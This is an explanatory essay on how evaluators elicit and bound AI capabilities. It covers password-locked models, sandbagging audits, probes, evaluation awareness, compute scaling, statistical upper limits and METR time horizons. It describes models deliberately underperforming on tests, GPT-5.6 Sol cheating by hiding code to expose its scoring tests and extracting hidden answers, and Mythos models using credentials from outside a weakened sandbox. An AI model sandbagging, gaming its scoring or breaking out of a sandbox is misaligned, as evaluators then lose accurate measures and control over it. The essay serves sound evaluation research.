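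People may use a model in ways that its developer didn't try. In *human-bounding* elicitation, a team of testers stands in for these people by building harnesses, writing prompts or training the model further. The team's result is an upper limit on what these people could get the model to do if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists likely to be working alone. The same team would be much less capable than all the people who might experiment with a model whose weights are public, taken together.

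The bound also holds only while the deployment stays the same. If someone publishes a better harness, the team has to repeat its tests. If the new results are worse, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still respond, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

The other problem is that the model may behave differently in use than it did in the test. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation addresses this by testing a version of the model that is at least as dangerous as the real one might be. Redwood Research discusses two ways to make such a version.

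The easier way is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This assumes that the developer has thought of all the likely reasons why the model might underperform, and that the training removed them. The assumption is reasonable for reluctance to cause harm, because the developer can include some dangerous tasks in the training. It is less reliable for a model that underperforms only on a few important tests, because the training may never affect that behaviour.

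The other way is to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further, in this case on examples of the dangerous task. The testers then measure its performance on examples they left out of the training. For this to work, a model that underperforms on the test examples must also underperform on the training examples, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must change its behaviour.

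The second of these requirements fails if people can't demonstrate or recognise the best answer. A model that has learned to copy a human expert's method may do worse than it would with a method better suited to its own strengths. Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar problem about kinds of security flaws that no person has discovered, because nobody could write training examples for finding them.

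The two accounts are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided that the testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous capabilities. The test results would then be an upper bound on what those attackers can do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart are most doubtful about evaluating a system that pursues harmful goals of its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

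### Skills locked behind a password

To find out how often testers miss an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

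The paper also distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In a test of French vocabulary, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't.

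This definition excludes most of the prompts that the universality argument depends on, because those prompts supply the program. However, there is no sharp line between a hint and a solution, and Greenblatt and colleagues don't offer one. They also concede that under their definition it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability.

The models had about 7 billion weights and were locked on tasks that included programming and mathematics. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains much less information. Training on one subject sometimes also restored performance in another, even when the two had different passwords.

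Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model overtook the weaker model but often stayed well below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers without showing it any, recovered most of the performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model so rarely produced a correct answer that there was little to reward.

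These models were small, and their makers built them to study elicitation, not to defeat it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by dividing researchers into two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The second team had 160 hours of work to identify the underperformers by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal values.

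The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Changing the prompt raised the scores of harmless models about as much as those of the underperformers, and even unrelated prompts, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised scores. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right, compared with an average of two and a half for tossing a coin for each model.

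But an evaluator who wants an upper bound doesn't need to know whether a model is hiding something, as long as the evaluator can elicit the hidden performance. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. The researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game, because the team had run out of time to set up training for a task that involved tools. Training on other tasks restored performance less reliably.

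For that model, fine-tuning raised the score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the demonstration probably taught the model something as well as unlocking what it already knew. Some harmless models also gained about 10 points on particular tests from a single demonstration. An evaluator who uses this method may therefore overestimate what the released model can do. Overestimating is the safer mistake when setting an upper bound, although it could lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily.

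The experiments suggest that testers will rarely miss an ability if people can demonstrate it and the testers fine-tune the model on the same kind of task. They don't establish the miss rate for a frontier model, because Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models across a trial game and the final one, used tests with clear right answers, and built both underperformers in the final game from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked skill may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds for other reasons.

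### Gains from better tools and more attempts

Most underestimates happen because testers used a weak harness or stopped too soon, not because of hidden skills. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to avoid this, such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which methods like these improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

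Researchers at the institute follow a checklist. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep the test material separate from the material they use to develop prompts, and fix obvious faults, such as the model using a tool incorrectly. They record which techniques helped and which didn't. They also consider what different attackers could do, since a criminal with little technical skill couldn't build an elaborate system of cooperating agents. The checklist makes it easier to judge how hard the testers tried, but it doesn't show how much better someone else would do.

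McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the gains from some deliberately simple methods. In the main experiment, they tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They raised the token budget, had the model summarise older text when its context filled up, and let it submit more than one answer. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the gain from a larger token budget on HealthBench, which is on that benchmark's own scale.

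| Benchmark | Usual budget and extended budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
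| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. They still show that testers could easily mistake a feature of their setup for a limit of the model. On HealthBench, extra tokens beyond the usual budget made almost no difference, while a second or third submission often did. McFadyen and colleagues say that weak gains from a larger budget should be attributed to their method, since other tools or ways of using the tokens might do better.

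The gains from repeated submissions also depend on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone writing an exploit can test each version, but someone with a hard history question may have no way to check the answers, so the lower figure is closer to what the second person would get.

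A tester who sets a small token budget may also miss abilities that ordinary users could afford to use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

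If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out. A score close to 100% can't serve as an upper bound either, because finding an upper bound requires tasks that the system fails. The longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber suites would take a person up to 12 hours. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on them, so AISI couldn't determine how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks.

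### Models that underperform on purpose

*Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The password-locked models are only a substitute for this, because their makers trained them to underperform. A model that sandbagged of its own accord would have to recognise the test and do worse in response.

According to *Propensities Please* (2026), sandbagging is harder to detect than other kinds of misbehaviour because it means performing below the model's true capability, which may be unknown. Testers can catch a lie about a fact by looking up the fact, but when a model fails a hard chemistry question, they can't look up whether it could have answered correctly. In the password experiments, they could compare the model's performance with and without the password.

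Some researchers use small classifiers called *probes* to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. The survey in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes work better on some models than on others and generalize poorly from one type of deception to another. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes correctly identified one of the two underperformers, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

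Psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory problems look for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer by guessing is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, so their scores didn't reveal that they were underperforming. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, though a score below chance would still be strong evidence of it.

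*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test but do badly for some other reason, so *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) checked whether reasoning about the test caused models to underperform. In nearly all the cases it examined, the chain of thought stated the intention to underperform, and this reasoning led to the poor result. Testers could therefore find such cases by reading the chain of thought. But the researchers designed the situations to bring out this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models deliberately underperform in ordinary evaluations. Future models may also be able to do so without writing their reasons down.

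Evaluation awareness matters for misuse as well as for autonomous systems. Testers can usually stand in for users because both deal with the same model. But if a model does worse only when it recognises a test, testers see a weaker system than users do, and they may not notice however skilled they are at writing prompts. The same can happen without any intent to deceive, if the model produces a less knowledgeable persona in tests than in use. Fine-tuning on the task may help in both cases, because it rewards good performance regardless of why the model performed badly.

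### When a failure supports an upper bound, and for whom

A failed test supports an upper bound on what someone could do with a system if the testers had at least as much skill, access and money as that person. The same result may therefore be good evidence about one group and poor evidence about another.

| Whom the bound covers | What the testers need | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of a hosted product | The same product and tools, with a larger budget than users would pay for | A better method becomes widely known |
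| Skilled attackers using a hosted product | A stronger team, a helpful-only model and fine-tuning on the dangerous task | The attackers know more than the testers, as a government agency might |
| Anyone who has the weights | The ability to match all the training and tools that outsiders might use | Outsiders can keep improving their methods indefinitely |
| The system acting on its own | Training that reliably brings out abilities of the relevant kind | The system has abilities that people can't demonstrate or recognise |

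Suppose a developer wants to know whether amateurs could use its hosted model to write exploits for a certain kind of software. The developer gives a helpful-only version to security specialists, who fine-tune it on good examples and let it run ten times as long as most customers would pay for. They try several harnesses, and extra effort stops raising the score. They read the failed runs and find that the failures come from reasoning errors, not refusals or broken tools. If the model still can't write the exploits, the developer has good grounds to say that amateurs won't get them from this version of the product in the near future.

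The conclusion depends partly on advantages that only the testers had. An amateur can't fine-tune the model or remove its refusals through the hosted product, but could do both with a copy of the weights. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the weights leak, attackers have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators. The developer's upper limit therefore depends on its computer security as well as its tests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to allow for years of work by strangers, and a few weeks of unsuccessful attempts by testers are much weaker evidence of what strangers could achieve.

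The hardest case is a system acting on its own. For tasks that people can do well, testers can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, and the password experiments give some reason to expect this to bring out a hidden ability. Testers could strengthen that evidence by locking the same skill in a copy of the model and checking that their method recovers it. But they can only run this check on performance that somebody has already seen. If a system could find security flaws of a kind unknown to any expert, testers would have no demonstrations to train it on and no known level of performance to recover, so failing to bring out the ability would be weak evidence that the system lacked it.

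## How to put a number on a limit: trials, budgets and task length

Even if a strong team fails to get a system to do a task, the system might still succeed once in a thousand attempts, or with ten times the budget. Evaluators can estimate how likely this is, but a new prompt or harness can invalidate the assumptions behind their estimates.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of failures would be a remarkable coincidence, so we can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest value left is

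p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

"95% confidence" in these limits means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test.

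Even a 1% success rate gives someone who makes a thousand independent attempts a 99.996% chance of at least one success. To show that a thousand attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing even one success, testers have to lower the limit on the success rate to about 0.005%, which takes some 58,000 failures in a row. This matters less if no one can tell a success from the failures.

The limit covers only the kind of task and prompt that the testers sampled. If they drew 300 prompts at random from those that ordinary users write, the limit applies to other prompts from ordinary users. It doesn't apply to a specialist's prompt that describes a better method, or to one that contains a complete program for the task, because such prompts had almost no chance of being sampled. So 300 failures can't refute the claim that some prompt would work. The limit can hold even if that claim is true,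 because the working prompt may be one that almost certainly no one would think of.

The system also has to stay the same, so testers have to restart the count if the model version or harness changes. The attempts have to be independent too. If testers run one prompt 300 times on a deterministic model, they get the same answer every time and learn no more than from a single run. If they write ten prompts and run each 30 times, and success depends almost entirely on the prompt, they have something closer to 10 trials than 300, which puts the limit at about 26%.

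### Forecasting a rare success

Counting failures does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities to capture that difference. They studied whether Claude models from 2024 would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated the chance that the model would give a particular harmful answer to each query. They could measure a chance of one in a million on a query where ordinary sampling would have shown only refusals.

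If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by about the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000. For 100,000 queries it is about 1 in 2,400.

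The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their approach when the model refuses. The models had also been trained to withhold this information, so the experiment mostly measured how often refusals fail. The method is harder to apply to a skill such as finding a long proof, because a correct answer can take so many forms that nobody can add up their probabilities. Testers then have to estimate each query's chance of success by sampling many answers, which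 takes much more compute.

### Covering many settings

Users try a system in many settings, and a limit that holds in one may not hold in another. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out how many tests it takes to cover m settings, which they call environments. To estimate the success rate in one environment to within ε, a tester needs on the order of 1/ε² tests. If the environments are unrelated, results from one are no help with the others, so the total is on the order of

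m / ε²

Testing 100 environments to an accuracy of five percentage points takes 100 ÷ 0.05², or 40,000 tests, up to a constant factor. Looking only for the worst case, such as the environment where an attacker would succeed most often, doesn't reduce this number, because nobody knows beforehand which environment that is.

The tester needs far fewer tests if the environments share many tasks. Banks and hospitals both run web servers, for example, so a test of web server flaws is evidence about both. The tester can draw one common sample and weight its items differently for each environment. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests then depends on how much the environments overlap, and grows only with the logarithm of m. If the overlap stays the same, going from 100 environments to 10,000 less than doubles the number of tests.

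They also prove a negative result about claims that cover every input. Their theorem is about the number of inputs on which a program fails, but the proof also works for successes. A program that takes 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and it might succeed only on one block of a million consecutive inputs. Such a program can be very small, since it only has to compare the input with the two ends of the block. By the theorem, no tester limited to 270,000 queries can reliably tell it from a program that never succeeds, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

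This fits the 3/n rule, since 270,000 failures on random inputs rule out only success rates above about 1 in 90,000, and the program succeeds on about one input in a million. The theorem also shows that choosing the queries cleverly won't help enough unless the tester knows something about where the successes might be. For instance, if a tester knew that any system with the ability would succeed on at least half the inputs, a few dozen random tests would be enough.

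### How success rises with the budget

So far we have assumed a fixed budget for each attempt. To see what a larger budget would do, evaluators plot the share of runs that succeed within a given number of tokens. In the cyber tests that AISI ran with Irregular, each doubling of the tokens per attempt added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20% to 40% takes 16 times as many tokens, and so does going from 40% to 60%. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

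An evaluator who wants an upper limit needs to know whether the curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the curve is rising at about 10 points per tenfold increase, well above the one-point threshold. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million.

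The standard is too sensitive to chance to show on its own whether a curve is flat. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success during the last doubling works out to 0.7 points per tenfold increase, and two work out to 1.3, so a single run can change the result. A curve that gains nothing over several doublings is better evidence, but only about the harness tested.

A curve can also flatten because the model has nearly finished the test. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that AISI scores by 32 milestones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, so only Sonnet's plateau might indicate a limit to its ability.

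A fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Irregular suggests also calculating the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point roughly indicates what the ability would cost someone who spent money sensibly.

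### Unsolved mathematics at $300 a problem

A test on unsolved mathematical problems shows how much a limit can depend on money and repeated attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a plausible but mistaken argument would not pass.

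GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
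|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run therefore missed three problems that the same model could solve. Every success on those three cost more than $300, but money wasn't the only obstacle, because some attempts at each problem failed.

Of the other 63 problems, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. All 172 attempts failed. Putting 172 into the formula gives a limit of 1.7% per attempt, but that is too low because the group includes only problems on which every attempt failed. The limit is also an average, so Astra could still have a good chance of solving one of the problems. For a single problem with three failures, the formula rules out only success rates above 63%. Problem 548 would be among the unsolved ones if its one successful attempt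 had failed.

The other four models each had no successes in 68 attempts, which puts an upper limit of 4.3% on each model's success rate. That is above Astra's score of 3%, so the totals alone are weak evidence that any one of these models is worse than Astra. The results on individual problems are more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, and none of the other models solved either.

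The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so they may also have found arguments that they couldn't formalise within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet formalised. A failure on this benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't produce a checked proof for $300 than that it lacks the mathematical ability.

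Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. They don't contradict Astra's score, which is for one attempt per problem at a fixed price. But they show that the September results were not a limit on what AI could do with these problems within the next two months.

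### How METR measures task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for models released since 2019.

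To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model on software tasks of many different lengths. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. The fit picks the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures.

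Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task, 20% for an eight-hour task and 10% for an 18-hour task. The horizon is therefore not an upper limit on the length of task a model can do. If attempts are independent, a model that tries an eight-hour task ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. On this curve, the chance of success on a single attempt doesn't fall to 1% until the task takes 198 hours. If the test suite has no tasks that long, the 198-hour figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

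The estimate also depends on the budget and the tasks. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best models at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. AISI has kept the lower cap for some comparisons because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

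METR reports a range with each estimate. It put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate fitted the trend of earlier models, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

The method did not give a reliable horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

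| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the fit, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

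METR normally scores cheating as failure, which makes sense for crediting a model only with what it has legitimately done. But this could set an upper limit on capability too low, which is the unsafe error, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. An evaluator would have to fix the tasks and run them again, or allow for that possibility, which leaves no useful limit in this case.

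METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

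### When to extend a curve, and by how much to be wrong

Testers often can't run as many attempts or use as many tokens as all of a system's users together, so they have to extend a curve beyond their data. This is most reasonable when the system and the type of task stay the same and the curve has risen steadily over several tenfold increases in budget. Testers can check the method by hiding part of their own results. If they have runs of up to 50 million tokens, they can fit a curve to the results up to 5 million, forecast the rest and compare the forecast with the hidden results. A good forecast over one tenfold increase is some reason to trust a forecast over the next, but very little reason to trust one for a thousand times the budget.

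Forecasts about future models are riskier because the system changes. The study *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could complete without writing a chain of thought. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra's horizon was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. A new harness can make a forecast just as wrong, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows suggests.

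A safety margin should therefore be based on how wrong similar forecasts have been. For each past forecast, the evaluator divides the true value by the predicted one, then picks a margin that would have covered 95% of the cases. If the true value was at most four times the forecast in 19 cases out of 20, the margin is a factor of four. Margins may have to be large. About 28% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more than ten times too high or too low, so even a tenfold margin might not have covered 95% of them.

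Evaluators without such a record can start from the shifts that others have measured. Suppose a developer measures a horizon of two hours at 2.5 million tokens, but its users can afford 50 million. AISI's results suggest multiplying by seven for the budget, and METR's revision for GPT-5 suggests another factor of 1.55 for the choice of tasks:

2 hours × 7 × 1.55 ≈ 22 hours

This is only a rough guide, because the two factors come from different kinds of tasks and it doesn't account for better harnesses or repeated attempts. But it does show that a developer who would add safeguards at eight hours can't safely rely on a measurement of two hours. The developer could also avoid much of the margin by testing at 50 million tokens, which would remove the factor of seven.

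## How to word a capability claim so that the evidence supports it

A developer who tests a system and reports its limit as "the model cannot do X" leaves out the tools, the budget and the people the limit applies to, so a reader can't tell what would prove the claim wrong. A claim that the evidence can support has eight parts.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| System and version | The exact model, the harness and the safeguards in force |
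| Tools and memory | What the system can run, read and store |
| Elicitation | Who tried to improve its performance, how and for how long |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money per attempt |
| Tasks | What the system attempted, and why this is evidence about the ability in question |
| Trials and interval | The number of attempts and successes, and the success rates they rule out |
| Users | The people the limit covers, with their skill and access |
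| Date and expiry | When the test took place, and which changes would void the claim |

It can be hard to tell which system a capability claim describes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers it. A tester who asks Fable for an exploit may therefore be grading Opus 4.8. Even if a tester correctly reports that Fable won't write exploits, that finding describes Fable's safeguards, and the same model may write exploits when used as Mythos.

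The choice between "does" and "can" also matters. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is evidence that Mythos 5.2 breaks out less often under these conditions, but not that it is less able to break out.

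### Rewriting "Alder cannot find security flaws"

The model Alder and its evaluation are fictional. Alder 1.4 is a small language model that a company sells through a website. The product reads up to 200,000 tokens at once and summarises older text when a conversation gets long. It can't run code, browse the web or remember earlier conversations.

The company's testers collect 4,000 open-source C programs. Each has one serious memory flaw, which its maintainers fixed after Alder's training data ended. The testers set 100 programs aside for practice and pick 300 of the others at random for the test. To pass, Alder has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one.

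Three security specialists spend six weeks on the practice programs. They train away the model's refusals, fine-tune it on worked examples and try many prompts, until more effort no longer improves its results. The resulting model then gets one attempt at each of the 300 programs, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt. It identifies the faulty function in 36 programs but never writes an input that causes the crash.

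The company's first draft of its claim is "Alder cannot find security flaws". This is false, since Alder located the flaw in 12% of the programs. The second draft describes what happened:

*Alder 1.4, without a code tool, crashed none of 300 C programs with known memory flaws.*

No cleverer prompt can refute this, because it is a record of a single test. For the same reason, it doesn't limit what Alder might do tomorrow. The third draft turns the record into a limit, using the rule that 300 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 1%:

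*Alder 1.4, without a code tool and with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, crashes such programs in fewer than 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence.*

"Such programs" has to mean programs from the same collection. An attacker would rather have flaws that nobody has found yet. If these are harder to find than known flaws, the test is a cautious substitute. But neglected software may be full of easy flaws, so the company has to justify the comparison.

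The claim still doesn't mention any users. Specialists had improved the version that failed, so the company can reasonably expect ordinary customers to do no better. At a 1% success rate, a customer who tries five different programs has just under a 5% chance of crashing at least one, but a customer who tries 100 has a 63% chance. The final version therefore includes the number of attempts:

*In June 2026 the company tested Alder 1.4 with a 200,000-token window and without a code tool, web access or lasting memory. Three specialists had spent six weeks improving its performance, including by fine-tuning. Alder attempted 300 C programs, picked at random from a collection with known memory flaws, once each and with up to 5 million tokens per attempt. It named the faulty function in 36 and crashed none, which rules out a success rate above 1% on this collection at 95% confidence. The company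 therefore expects that a website customer without security training who tries five such programs has less than a 5% chance of crashing any. This expectation lapses if the model changes, if the product gains a code tool or more memory, if customers can fine-tune the model, or if a better method becomes widely known.*

### Which changes void which part

Adding a code tool weakens the claim more than the other changes do. Alder had already identified where to look in 36 programs, and with a code tool it could try one input after another until one caused a crash.

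| Change | Part affected | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The product gains a code tool | Tools | The record of the June test |
| The context window grows to a million tokens | Memory | Probably the limit for short programs |
| A customer pastes in an expert's method | Elicitation and users | The limit for customers without such a method |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Version and users | The limit, if their training is no better than the specialists' |
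| The price falls by 90% | Budget | The limit per attempt, though customers can afford ten times as many |

A customer might also supply a complete program, such as a fuzzer, which feeds random inputs to other software until that software crashes. Without a code tool, Alder would have to work through the fuzzer's steps itself and would probably run out of tokens long before it found a crash, so the claim would still hold. With a code tool, Alder could run the fuzzer, but it would contribute almost nothing to finding the crashes.

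In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of this kind with a real model. They planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines and had a model with 1.2 billion weights look for them. The full system, which also had pattern-matching rules and hand-made test inputs, found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines and caused no crashes. Riegler and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the system to these nine flaws, so the perfect score is poor evidence of how it would perform on other software. But the difference between the two results shows that the system's success depended almost entirely on conventional tools. Crediting "the model" with nine out of nine would be as misleading as claiming that Alder can't find flaws.

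### Inability arguments

Companies that run nuclear plants or railways often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. An *inability argument* is a safety case for AI based on the claim that the system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer has to establish six things.

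1. A red team, which plays the part of attackers, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability on these tasks.
5. The system will stay unable to do them as it learns or as the developer modifies it.
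6. The red team is good enough at thinking up harmful plans, compared with the users and the system.

The Alder test is evidence for the third point and some evidence for the fourth. The other four need separate support.

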